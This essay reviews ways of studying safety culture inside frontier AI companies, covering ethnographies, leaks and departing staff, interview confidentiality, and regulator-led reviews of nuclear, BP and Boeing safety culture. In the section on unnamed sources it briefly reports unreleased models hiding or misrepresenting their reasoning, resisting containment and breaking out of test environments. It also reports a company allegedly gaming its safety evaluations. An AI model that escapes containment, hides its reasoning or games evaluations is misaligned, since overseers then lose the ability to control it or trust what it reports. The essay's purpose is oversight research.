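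The team wanted real conversations between faculty and the university's teaching consultants, to train the chatbot and to judge it against. Recording real consultations might have damaged trust, so the team staged a few instead, but these took too much work to clean up. Next, 18 experts produced more than 130 conversations by typing replies to a simulated teacher. These were too few for training, so the team used them as a pattern for generating 1,000 artificial ones. It didn't have time to check the artificial conversations directly, and only looked at what the chatbot produced after training on them.

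The same thing happened with the evaluation. Experts began rating the chatbot's answers but found it tedious, so the developers took over because they thought they knew by then roughly what an expert would say. The developers also had a language model score the answers, and adjusted its instructions until its rankings were closer to the human ones.

Each of these steps was reasonable, and the team never decided that experts were unnecessary. But it ended up training the chatbot on conversations nobody had checked and relying mostly on developers and a language model to judge it. If an interviewer had asked whether experts were involved in the evaluation, the team could truthfully have said yes.

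The team also tended to discount criteria that were usually met, which would be worrying in safety testing. The technical lead explained, "If most of the scores are perfect, maybe that criterion is not important." This makes sense when comparing two models, because a test that both pass doesn't show which is better. But a safety test that every model has passed so far may be the one most worth keeping, because the first failure would be important.

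Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one team and stopped before the chatbot went into use, so they couldn't see whether the shortcuts mattered. Szymanski observed the team for 70.8 hours, about six hours a week. Regular meetings would account for 51 of those hours if she attended them all, so she probably saw the team discuss its work much more than she saw them do it.

### Graduate students who studied themselves

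In autoethnography, researchers analyze their own experience. *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) is an autoethnography by three graduate students who felt like outsiders in AI research. Over six months, they recorded 16 hours of conversation about why they felt that way, and then turned the main themes into three stories.

One story is about a data science assignment on predicting insurance risk from medical records. It told students to delete patients whose records were unusual. A discussion question asked them to think about who these people were and how leaving them out might hurt them. The assignment then continued without those patients, and because it was graded automatically, students had no way to object. The three authors thought they belonged to the groups being deleted, but they put their discomfort down to inexperience and moved on because they had other work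 to finish.

Schein would see this as a way newcomers learn what not to question. Students who complete enough assignments like this may learn to discuss ethics briefly and then carry on as planned, and some of them will go on to work at AI companies. In a later story, senior researchers warned the three against becoming "merely" the "ethics person" in their field. Someone who fears that label might say nothing in a meeting, and an observer couldn't tell why.

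The evidence is limited because three people who already agreed with one another chose which stories to tell. Raman and colleagues write as "we" throughout, so readers can't tell which of them experienced a given event. The professor who set the assignment might have had a good reason for it, and other students may have taken the discussion question more seriously. The stories show what this kind of training can feel like to someone who objects to it, but not how common it is or whether anything similar happens in companies.

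### The AI safety community

None of these four studies took place inside a frontier AI company. Engdahl came closest, because a large technology company took part in the benchmark project he studied, but he followed that project mainly through interviews and online records. Researchers who can't get access to a company can study the wider AI safety community instead, much as Gusterson studied weapons scientists in the town where they lived.

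Shazeda Ahmed and several colleagues studied this community's epistemic culture, the shared values and methods it uses to decide what it knows. They examined its online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They trace its ideas partly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to research on threats to humanity's survival. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, they conclude that the community will keep influencing debates about AI because its members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organizations. The same group has also studied how AI alignment researchers work.

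In *Encoding the Future*, the anthropologist Spencer Kaplan (2024) set out to follow two visions of the future through the work and lives of AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. In one, humanity flourishes because of AI, and in the other, AI destroys civilization. He planned to observe and interview people at industry sites and outside work. His dissertation examines why people who build many of the most capable systems often describe them as beyond comprehension and control, according to NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge (*Spencer Kaplan*). If he can show how this belief changes what they do at work, he will answer a question that interviews about severe risks mostly left open.

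*A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026) treats AI safety as a "space between fields", where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments exchange people, money and ideas. It combines an analysis of safety experiments, a map of who publishes with whom and a study of job advertisements. The sociologists Gil Eyal and Anna Thieser presented this work at Stanford in 2025. According to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), they studied 168 advertisements, all from the careers site 80,000 Hours. An advertisement shows what an organization wants applicants to think of it, so it is evidence of espoused values.

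The part on experiments is more useful for studying companies. It describes how safety researchers make a speculative danger concrete, for example by building a small artificial situation where a model misbehaves, or by showing that a kind of misbehavior is possible. A researcher who accepts such methods might take one bad result as a serious warning, while a product manager might take the same result as proof that the test was unrealistic. An observer who knows about this difference will better understand a team's arguments over whether a test is faulty.

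However, a study of the community can't replace a study of a company. Members of the community can persuade one another that a danger is real without having to decide together whether to release a model. A company's staff must make that decision while considering their budget, their boss and perhaps a partner waiting for an announcement. The executives, lawyers and salespeople who influence a release may never have read the community's forums.

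### Getting in

How much the four studies' researchers saw depended on their position.

| Study | Site | Time | Researcher's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engdahl | University laboratories and a benchmark project | Four years, including one month in one laboratory | Visiting sociologist |
| Wu | A foundation's AI laboratory | Three months | Paid intern who wrote some code |
| Szymanski and colleagues | A university chatbot team | 12 weeks | Team member with access to messages |
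| Raman and colleagues | University courses and research groups | Six months of discussions about past events | Their own subjects |

Engdahl found people through LinkedIn and at conferences, interviewed them, and then asked to visit their workplace or join a meeting. This works where a single employee can invite a guest. An engineer at a frontier AI company probably can't, so a researcher there would have to negotiate with managers and lawyers, who have more reason than the engineer to worry about what she might publish.

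Wu noticed that researchers who can do more of the programming gain more trust and see more of the technical work, a pattern he calls the "skill-to-access" ratio. Social scientists therefore have a good reason to learn to code, but the observers who see the most are also likely to be the ones who help build the product.

A company that gives a researcher access may want to read her drafts, and it has legitimate secrets to protect. Wu couldn't publish copies of most of the technical material he saw because it belonged to unfinished research. At a frontier AI company, the material a researcher couldn't publish might include the failed tests she came to study. A fair agreement would let the company correct errors and remove trade secrets by a fixed date, but not change the conclusions. It would also let the researcher report how many passages the company removed and on what subjects, because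 many cuts about safety testing would concern readers more than a few about computer chips.

### Work on screens that keeps changing

A researcher who has gained access still has to find a way to observe the work. Engdahl sat beside a developer who sometimes described what he was doing as he did it, and sometimes worked silently and then summarized what had happened on his screen. This is much more informative than watching someone type, although the developer still chose what to mention. Engdahl also read GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report faults, and Szymanski read her team's Slack channels. Such records would miss phone calls and private messages. The organizers of a conference panel listed by NomadIT warn that even digital ethnography, which studies people through their online activity, might fall short when companies rarely reveal what they are developing.

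Reading a team's messages also makes it harder to get consent. For the benchmark project, Engdahl got consent from the people he interviewed and wrote to the group's shared address to reach everyone else, but he acknowledges that this probably missed some people. In a company with thousands of employees, the most revealing message might come from someone who never agreed to take part.

The technology also changes during fieldwork. Engdahl describes a "reality rush", in which AI spread into so many areas that he couldn't decide what to follow, so he concentrated on particular projects. Wu's laboratory started a new round of experiments in December 2023, the last month of his fieldwork, so he couldn't report the results. A researcher at a frontier AI company might do better to follow a recurring decision than a particular model. By the time she publishes, few people will care how the company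 tested a model it has since replaced, but readers may still want to know whether a tester could delay a release.

### Thin fieldwork and shared outlooks

In *Key points for an ethnography of AI*, the anthropologists van Voorst and Ahlin welcome the growing interest in ethnography of AI but warn that careless fieldwork can distort the results. They ask for commitment, even on a short visit, and for trust between researchers and participants. They also ask researchers to look for what is subtle, ambiguous or missing, which they think people often overlook. In the example of the worrying test result, the most important fact about Tuesday's meeting may be that nobody mentioned moving the launch. A visitor who spent two days at the company and wrote down only what people said would have no reason to record that.

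By this standard, the number of hours a researcher spends observing is only a rough guide to the quality of the study. Szymanski's six hours a week were enough to trace a series of small compromises because she knew what the team had originally wanted. A researcher who saw only presentations could spend more time at a company and learn less.

But a researcher who stays long enough to earn people's trust may also come to share their outlook, as Perrow accused the Berkeley researchers of doing on aircraft carriers. The risk is greater at an AI company, where an observer may admire the technology or hope for a job. Szymanski tried to keep some distance by not leading any of the team's work and by discussing her interpretations with her co-authors. However, all of them were computer scientists, so they may have shared some of the team's assumptions about which shortcuts were sensible. An anthropologist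 or a nuclear inspector might have asked different questions about the same notes.

### Insiders and outsiders

Employees who observe their own company understand the jargon, hear what people say at lunch and can tell when a meeting is unusual. But they may have stopped noticing the assumptions that a study of safety culture is meant to uncover, and their employer can block publication or fire them. An outsider is more likely to ask about things employees take for granted and has less to lose by publishing unflattering findings, but the company can more easily steer her towards its best teams.

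One compromise is for social scientists and data scientists to work together. *We have opened a can of worms* describes a project in which they jointly studied the development of an AI system for detecting misinformation. The data scientists in such a team can explain why a shortcut is harmless, and the social scientists can ask what evidence supports that judgment. At a frontier AI company, though, the data scientists would normally be employees, and they might hold back if the findings looked bad for their employer.

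Who pays the researcher probably matters more than whether she has technical experience. Wu states that his research was academically independent, and there is no sign that the foundation interfered, but a paid intern at a frontier AI company would have more to lose by criticizing her employer. Kaplan worked at an AI startup before graduate school, and his funding comes from the National Science Foundation and two anthropological organizations, so he has some inside knowledge of the industry but doesn't depend on the people he studies for his income. The best candidate for a study inside a frontier AI company would be in a similar position, with enough technical skill to follow the work and a written agreement that limits what the company can remove from her findings.

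## Unnamed sources, departing staff and the limits of confidentiality

Until a researcher gets that kind of access, most accounts of life inside frontier AI companies will come from journalists and people who have quit. These accounts include things that no company would publish in a safety policy. But the sources choose what to tell, and readers often can't find out how they know it. It helps to ask who spoke, what they could have seen, and which of their claims someone else could check.

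### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI, published an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026 called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he criticized the company's reliance on "iterative deployment", or releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted safeguards more like those in aviation and nuclear power, and wrote that a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" was not taking enough care.

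He helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, which is its policy on severe risks, and he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models. Someone in that position would probably know what teams had tested before a launch and how late the results came in. He would have known less about decisions that executives made without his team.

Robinson also doesn't seem to have been acting on a grudge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". Matias (2026), who knows him, called him principled and pragmatic in a social media post. This is a reason to think Robinson meant what he wrote, but it isn't evidence of what happened at OpenAI.

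华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a rather breathless Chinese account of the essay, includes two checkable claims. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping planes in the air or reactors from melting down. Staff résumés would help to test this, although OpenAI may employ such people he never met. He also described a training run in which a monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't stop the model, and somebody ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. Anyone with access to OpenAI's logs should be able to check this. The pace he complained of is easier to confirm, since Tech Brew (2026) counted more than 20 model updates from OpenAI in a year, but working quickly doesn't necessarily mean the company is careless.

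According to the same Chinese account, Robinson was still advertising for a "safety transparency editor" on 10 September, less than a month before the essay appeared. An interviewer should ask him what changed in those weeks.

OpenAI replied that it will "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) offers some evidence for this, reporting that in August the company slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. But a company can hold back one model and still rush others, much as NASA stopped launching shuttles over faulty wiring while it accepted foam strikes.

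### Two dozen sources on unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They told her that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. They said that staff had struggled to contain these models in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning. People were debating whether to keep future models internal, or even whether to train them. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

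That is about as many people as Field and colleagues interviewed. Some of Mills's sources were employees with direct knowledge of what releasing the models could mean, while others were outside the two companies. But she describes the group as a whole only as "familiar with the internal debates", and a person can be familiar with a debate from taking part in it or from hearing about it from someone else. Her statement about "many employees" therefore depends partly on what sources believe their colleagues think. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), so even 30 sources who all worked there would be less than 0.6% of its staff.

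Readers also can't tell whether separate news stories rely on different people. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted one unnamed source describing "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers". If that source also spoke to Mills, anyone who treats the two stories as independent counts the same person twice.

The companies' own statements support parts of the account. Fortune (2026) reports that both announced in the summer that models had broken out of test environments and reached real computer systems, and that both paused some evaluations. In August, Anthropic published a report on an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it. So Anthropic does keep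 a strong model to itself, but instead of citing safety, it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never means to release. Mills's sources may have had other models in mind.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither reply contradicts the claim that employees are worried. An interviewer could ask who requested Anthropic's delay, how long it lasted and what it cost.

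### Former employees on Anthropic's culture

Nolan, writing for Fortune, reports that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown, citing three former employees and two people familiar with the company. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and most early employees came from the AI safety community. By November 2026 it was a public company worth more than $1 trillion. A spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision and wanted AI companies to compete on safety.

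The growth is documented, but its effect on the culture is harder to establish. Former employees can compare the early company with the one they left, but not with the company today. They may also miss working somewhere small. Still, their account fits the possibility raised earlier, that a company founded by worried people becomes less worried as it hires others. A researcher could test this by asking employees who joined in 2021 and those who joined last year what would delay a launch, and comparing their answers.

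Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Adler says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This opinion is secondhand, and Nolan doesn't describe Adler as having worked at Anthropic, so the quote is evidence of the company's reputation among safety researchers but only weak evidence of how its staff make decisions.

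### Jasmine Sun's off-the-record interviews

The journalist Jasmine Sun studied the AI industry by going to its parties and conferences in San Francisco and interviewing researchers at frontier companies, both friends and strangers, for an hour each, off the record. She described this work to the podcast host Qureshi in June 2026. Sun calls the conversations "AI ethnographies", but like Gusterson in Livermore, she mostly met people away from work.

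One of her questions was what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost everyone said they had no idea, and that few jobs might be left. It's a good question because people are unlikely to have a rehearsed company answer. But the answers are about the future of work, so they show little about how anyone handles a dangerous test result.

At a conference workshop, one man told Sun he worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be in charge after AI had overtaken human intelligence. Sun doesn't think this belief is common inside the companies, but readers could easily forget that caveat because the remark is so memorable. Nobody else can check how common the belief is, because she promised the speakers confidentiality and gives no counts.

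Her comments on the word "doomer" are more relevant to safety culture. She says that in Silicon Valley it has become a low-status label for people who want to slow AI down, and that it discourages young people from choosing safety work, though it affects technical safety research less. This seems to conflict with Field and colleagues' interviews, in which company researchers said that people regularly discussed the dangers at work. Both accounts could be right if employees are free to talk about a catastrophe but not to propose a delay. An interviewer could test this by asking what happened to the last person who proposed one.

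### Who leaves and who speaks

Employees who think their company is careless are probably more likely than others to leave, and more likely to talk to a reporter afterwards. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees think it is careless. In one year, 20 of those 100 leave, and 90 of the other 900 do. Five of the 20 and one of the 90 speak to the press. Readers hear from six former employees, five of whom (83%) call the company careless, although only 10% of the staff thought so.

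Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 had thought so, and that people left and spoke at the same rates. About 25 critics would speak, and nearly all the former employees in the press would be critics. There are five times as many critics as before, but in both cases readers see former employees who mostly agree. The number who speak is therefore more informative than their level of agreement. Readers would still need to know how willing former employees are to talk, which probably changes whenever a company fires someone for leaking.

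Some people resign without saying much about safety. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote that "the world is in peril" but didn't say why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Other people may then suggest a reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that he suspected other departing safety researchers shared his concerns, though he couldn't speak for all of them.

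Departing staff may also join a rival that benefits from their criticism. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing power to his team, and that it dissolved the team after he and his co-lead left. OpenAI closed two more teams concerned with the effects of advanced AI in October 2024 and February 2026. These closures support Leike's complaint whatever his motives, but a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere. Computing records would be better evidence because they would show whether the team ever got its 20%.

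The silence of people who stay is also hard to interpret. Curi reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of such pay usually comes as shares earned over several years, so quitting early can be very expensive. Some critics also stay because they hope to change things. For a 2024 report to the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of leading AI companies. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* describes employees who feared that going public would end their influence over important decisions.

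The best argument for listening to departing staff is that they often risk the most and know the most. Kokotajlo gave up shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI. People rarely give up that much money to say something they don't believe. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the Gladstone report, told TIME that the most knowledgeable people were often the most concerned. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher named Marks as saying, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

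When employees give up a lot to leave, their sacrifice is evidence that they are sincere, which is a good answer to anyone who dismisses them as disgruntled. But sincere people can be wrong, and not everyone who leaves makes a sacrifice. A star researcher with offers from three competitors loses little by resigning. The people who know most about the danger may also be more worried partly because worried people choose to study it.

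Criticism from current employees avoids several of these problems. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns, according to Curi. They had jobs to lose and could still see the work, so their support is probably stronger evidence than another resignation would have been.

### Exit agreements, dismissals and whistleblower law

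A non-disclosure agreement forbids someone to reveal confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when it is true and reveals no secrets. Until 2024 OpenAI required departing employees to accept both for life or risk losing shares they had already earned. The terms also barred them from mentioning the agreement. After Kokotajlo refused to sign, the news site Vox published the terms in May 2024. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers, released most former employees from it and said it would not take back their shares. Former employees still had to protect confidential information. Anthropic, which had used non-disparagement clauses in some agreements, said that year that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

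Because of these terms, we can learn very little from the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024. Before each interview, researchers should ask the participant what she has signed, since she may need legal advice about what she can discuss. They should also report how many participants answered under some restriction.

Current employees can also lose their jobs for talking. Curi reports that in October 2026 OpenAI fired three people for allegedly mishandling sensitive information and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" that keeps its systems safe. Outsiders can't tell whether someone gave a product plan to a competitor or described a failed test to an academic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024 over an alleged leak, says he shared a document about safety with three outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI disputed his wider account of why he lost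 his job, but an employee who reads about the case might reasonably decline an interview.

Whistleblower law gives such an employee limited help. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers from punishment for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but only if their job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The protection doesn't cover interviews with journalists or academics.

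US federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. This should include Anthropic's staff, now that the company is listed. But rushing a safety test isn't fraud unless the company misled investors about it. European Union law also protects some disclosures to the public, for instance when an official report has brought no action or the danger is imminent. A researcher studying an American company should still assume that her participants have no legal protection for talking to her.

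### Whether a court could demand interview notes

Between 2001 and 2006, interviewers for an oral history project at Boston College recorded dozens of former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland. The project promised them in their contracts that nobody else would hear the tapes without their consent until they died. The project director's own agreement with the college limited confidentiality to what American law allowed, but the interviewees' contracts left out this limit. In 2011, US prosecutors acting for the British authorities subpoenaed tapes for an investigation into the 1972 murder of Jean McConville. The college and the interviewers fought the subpoenas in court. A federal appeals court cut the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11, but did not accept that the promise of confidentiality could block the subpoenas.

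Police in Northern Ireland used the tapes to arrest several people and charge one of them, Ivor Bell. In 2019 the judge excluded the recordings as unreliable, partly because people who thought their words would stay secret might have felt as free to lie or exaggerate as to tell the truth. Confidentiality therefore doesn't automatically make interviews more honest. An engineer who knows that nobody will identify her can safely admit a mistake or blame a colleague for it.

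The same appeals court had ruled in favor of researchers in 1998. Two business professors, Michael Cusumano and David Yoffie, had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees of the software company Netscape, and its competitor Microsoft wanted their notes and tapes for an antitrust case. The court refused to make the professors hand them over, partly because Microsoft could question the employees itself. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is in a different federal circuit, where the appeals court upheld the jailing of Rik Scarce, a sociology student who had refused to tell a grand jury about his conversations with animal rights activists. He spent more than five months in jail in 1993.

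These cases have practical relevance for researchers who study AI companies. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. In November California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times. No public report suggests that either the FTC or California has sought a researcher's notes, but the FTC can demand documents from people it isn't investigating and go to court if they refuse.

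As in the Microsoft case, a judge would probably ask whether investigators could get the same facts elsewhere. They don't need an engineer's interview about the failed test if the company's logs contain it. But if someone deleted the result, the interview may be the only record, so the researcher's most revealing material may also be the hardest to protect.

American researchers who study health can often get a federal certificate that blocks most legal demands for participants' identities, but a study of launch decisions probably wouldn't qualify. A consent form should therefore promise confidentiality only as far as the law allows. The researcher can also agree in advance to delete recordings and the list of names on a fixed date, but she has to stop deleting once an investigation looks likely, because destroying evidence can be a crime. If she wants to reduce hindsight bias by interviewing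 the same people before and after a launch, she needs to keep their names until the second interview.

### How three details identify one person

Even if nobody subpoenas the notes, readers may work out who an unnamed participant is by combining details about them. This is called deductive disclosure. Suppose the engineer who found 6 dangerous answers in 50 leaves her company in March and later gives an interview. The company employed 400 people that year. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of them still fit the description as the study adds details about her.

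| Detail added | Exact wording | People who fit | Broader wording | People who fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Worked at the company | 400 | Worked at the company | 400 |
| Role | Research engineer | 90 | Technical employee | 260 |
| Team | Model testing | 7 | Worked on models | 150 |
| Leaving date | Left in March | 1 | Left during the year | 12 |

No single detail would identify her. Ninety people are research engineers, and perhaps five people across all roles left in March. But together the exact details describe only her, and her former manager could identify her in a minute with a staff list.

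The broader wording fits 12 people, but they aren't equally likely to have given the interview. If only three had complained about testing, the manager will suspect those three. What she says can also identify her. Anyone at that Tuesday's meeting will recognize a story in which 6 failures became 1 after somebody reworded the prompts, however vaguely the study describes her job. If the study labels all her quotes "Participant 7", readers can combine the clues in them. Removing the labels would prevent this, but then readers couldn't tell whether ten critical quotes came from ten people or from one.

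### What the safeguards cost

Merged job categories hide what a participant could have seen. A "technical employee" might be the engineer who ran a test or someone who heard about it later. Researchers can restore much of this information by stating whether the speaker saw each event, heard about it from someone who did, or was repeating a rumor. This reveals much less about the speaker than a job title does, and it would have made Mills's two dozen sources easier to judge.

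Much more is lost when the employer is also unnamed. According to TIME, the Gladstone report names neither the employees nor their companies. It cites a person with "direct knowledge" of one company's practices, who judged that the company was gaming its safety evaluations by adjusting models to pass them. Readers can't check this serious accusation, and the company can't answer it without knowing that it is the one accused.

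With quote review, participants read their quotes before publication and can ask for changes. They know better than the researcher which phrase or anecdote a colleague would recognize. But they may also remove what embarrasses them, or soften a criticism once the model in question has been out for months without obvious harm. A researcher can limit this by accepting cuts only to prevent identification, avoid legal risk or remove factual errors, and by reporting how many she made for each reason, though readers still won't know what the missing passages contained.

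A composite account merges several participants into one character. It protects them well, but it can create events that never happened. Suppose one tester finds a data leak, another loses an argument with a manager, and a third moves to a different team. A composite tester who does all three seems to have been moved as punishment for reporting the leak, which happened to none of them. Nobody can check the story against a single date or test log, either. Composites can be useful in training, where the aim is to get people talking, but researchers shouldn't count them as evidence of what a company did.

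Another option is to let a second researcher, bound by the same promise of confidentiality, compare the published account with the transcripts. This would give readers some assurance that the quotes are real and in context, although a court could demand the material from her too. She also couldn't tell whether the engineer's story was true. An auditor with access to the company's test logs might be able to, but would need to examine many launches, because requesting only that Tuesday's records would identify the engineer.

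## Interviews by auditors and regulators

An auditor who reads a company's test logs before interviewing its staff can ask much more precise questions than a journalist who has only the staff's accounts. Government inspectors can often demand records, enter a site and choose whom to speak to. But an interviewer's official standing also changes the answers, because the consequences of disclosure are different. An engineer who tells a sociologist about a skipped test risks embarrassment if readers recognize her, whereas if she tells an inspector, her employer may face a penalty and she may have to explain why she didn't object at the time.

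Svensson (2010), in *How Do Inspectors Assess Another Organization's Safety Culture?*, interviewed 13 inspectors at a European civil aviation authority and found that they had no single standard approach. They used the idea of culture to explore informal habits that might affect safety, especially those that didn't match official procedures. That flexibility is sensible, but two inspectors could reach different verdicts on the same airline, and the airline would struggle to find out why.

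### How UK nuclear inspectors study culture

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees 36 nuclear sites in the UK, wrote down a method in 2020. Shaw, one of ONR's principal inspectors, describes it in *Influencing improvements in safety culture using qualitative research methods* (2021).

ONR expects companies to assess their own culture, so its inspectors usually study one or two aspects where they have already noticed trouble, such as whether staff raise concerns. They first ask whether the trouble is a symptom of something else. If a company can't get its staff to report incidents, for example, a few exploratory interviews might reveal that workers don't think managers care about safety. Setting a target for the number of reports wouldn't fix that. The inspectors then write research questions and a proposal covering the study's scope and the time and people it needs.

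Next they invite particular people to interview rather than relying on volunteers, because those who wouldn't volunteer often hold the views most worth hearing. An invitation from a regulator is also harder to ignore than a cold email from an academic, which should reduce non-response. In focus groups, they may put people of the same grade together so that nobody has to criticize a boss who is in the room. They also review documents and observe work, and check these sources and the conversations against one another. If people in a focus group say that supervisors skip the briefing before a job, an inspector can watch a few briefings.

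The inspectors begin their analysis with a list of themes taken from a model of safety culture or from research on the problem at hand. They code one or two transcripts, change the list where it doesn't fit, and apply the revised list to the rest of the material. They also look for ideas that many people imply but few state outright, since these may point to what Schein calls underlying assumptions. Finally, they write a report, share it with the company and usually present the main findings at a workshop. Starting with a list is quicker than using grounded theory, but inspectors may give too little attention to things that aren't on it.

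ONR tried these methods at a company that Shaw doesn't name. In 2018, after a series of breaches of safety rules, inspectors held focus groups and interviews there. Participants thought managers treated safety as important but secondary to the work schedule, and most participants were actively disengaged from their work. The company spent the next two years trying to improve.

ONR returned in late 2020 with inspectors who had taken three days of training in qualitative research. They interviewed managers by video, planned separate focus groups for five kinds of staff, and watched work on two shifts. One inspector, who had to take the site's induction courses anyway, studied those too. Throughout the material, the inspectors noticed a division they called "us and them". People called workers "the blue hats" and managers "the white hats", after the colors of their helmets.

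The inspectors found that workers now thought managers gave safety more weight relative to the schedule, but views on fairness had hardly changed. ONR used the findings to refocus its oversight of the company's efforts to improve its culture. This was a modest regulatory decision, and Shaw doesn't report that any license or penalty depended on the findings.

The improvement is less certain. The second study was more rigorous than the first, so some of the difference in their findings could come from the method. Two of the inspectors and a member of the company's staff had taken part in both studies, and they may have been inclined to see change after encouraging it for two years. The pandemic kept some people away from the focus groups, and the inspectors suspected that they had stopped before reaching saturation.

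Having a company employee on the team made the results more credible to managers, but a worker might say less with a colleague from another department taking notes. ONR also stops the research and switches to its usual enforcement process if inspectors uncover something that may require enforcement. A worker who knows this has a good reason to mention poor communication but leave out a forged inspection record.

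### The Baker panel on BP

After the Texas City explosion in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to set up an independent panel to examine its safety culture. The panel was to concentrate on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks rather than falls and cuts. BP formed and paid for an 11-member panel. Former US Secretary of State James Baker led it, and its members included a union safety official who had worked at a chemical plant in Texas City and an admiral who had directed the Navy's nuclear propulsion program.

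The panel studied all five of BP's US refineries through interviews, site visits, a staff survey and company documents (Rodriguez, 2011, *Impact of BP Baker Report*). It spoke to hundreds of people, from hourly workers to executives. Managers generally gave more favorable survey answers than operators and maintenance workers. The panel also found large differences between sites. Managers and workers trusted one another at the Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, but much less at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting. An accurate report based on Cherry Point alone could therefore have badly misled readers about BP as a whole.

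In *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007), Baker, Bowman and colleagues warn that a long period without an accident can make a company complacent: "People can forget to be afraid." As Izundu reported at the time, they concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of good process safety, an error that had reassured its executives before the explosion.

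CNN Money's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reports that the panel found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to cut costs, whereas the Chemical Safety Board had blamed "drastic cost-cutting" for the disaster. Both could be right, because budget cuts can make a refinery dangerous without anybody intending it. Interviews are also a poor way to establish intent, because an executive who knowingly traded safety for savings is unlikely to admit it to a panel, and so is hard to distinguish from one who never considered the trade-off.

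### The expert panel on Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees act on its behalf in checking that the company's airplanes meet safety rules. Boeing pays these employees while they judge its work, much as a frontier AI company pays the staff who test its models. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered a review of how well Boeing managed safety and whether it could be trusted to check its own airplanes for the FAA.

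The FAA's expert panel on Boeing worked from March 2023 to February 2024. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, the panel drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and met employees at six sites. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Interviewees doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect someone who raised a problem. Boeing had reorganized the unit that acts for the FAA, which made retaliation harder, but managers could still punish the unit's members through their salaries or furlough ranking.

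Boeing's written procedures for managing safety reflected international and FAA standards, but employees found them complicated and confusing, and many weren't sure what their own role was. A reviewer who read only the procedures would probably have been reassured. The Air Current quotes the panel's conclusion that the documents, surveys and interviews together "did not provide objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" that matched what Boeing said about itself.

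News of serious quality problems at Boeing broke while the panel was working, and the panel admits that this amplified its concerns. The news may therefore have made some answers sound worse than they would have a year earlier. But the panel's most useful findings, such as the one about salaries and furloughs, concern arrangements that somebody could check regardless of the news.

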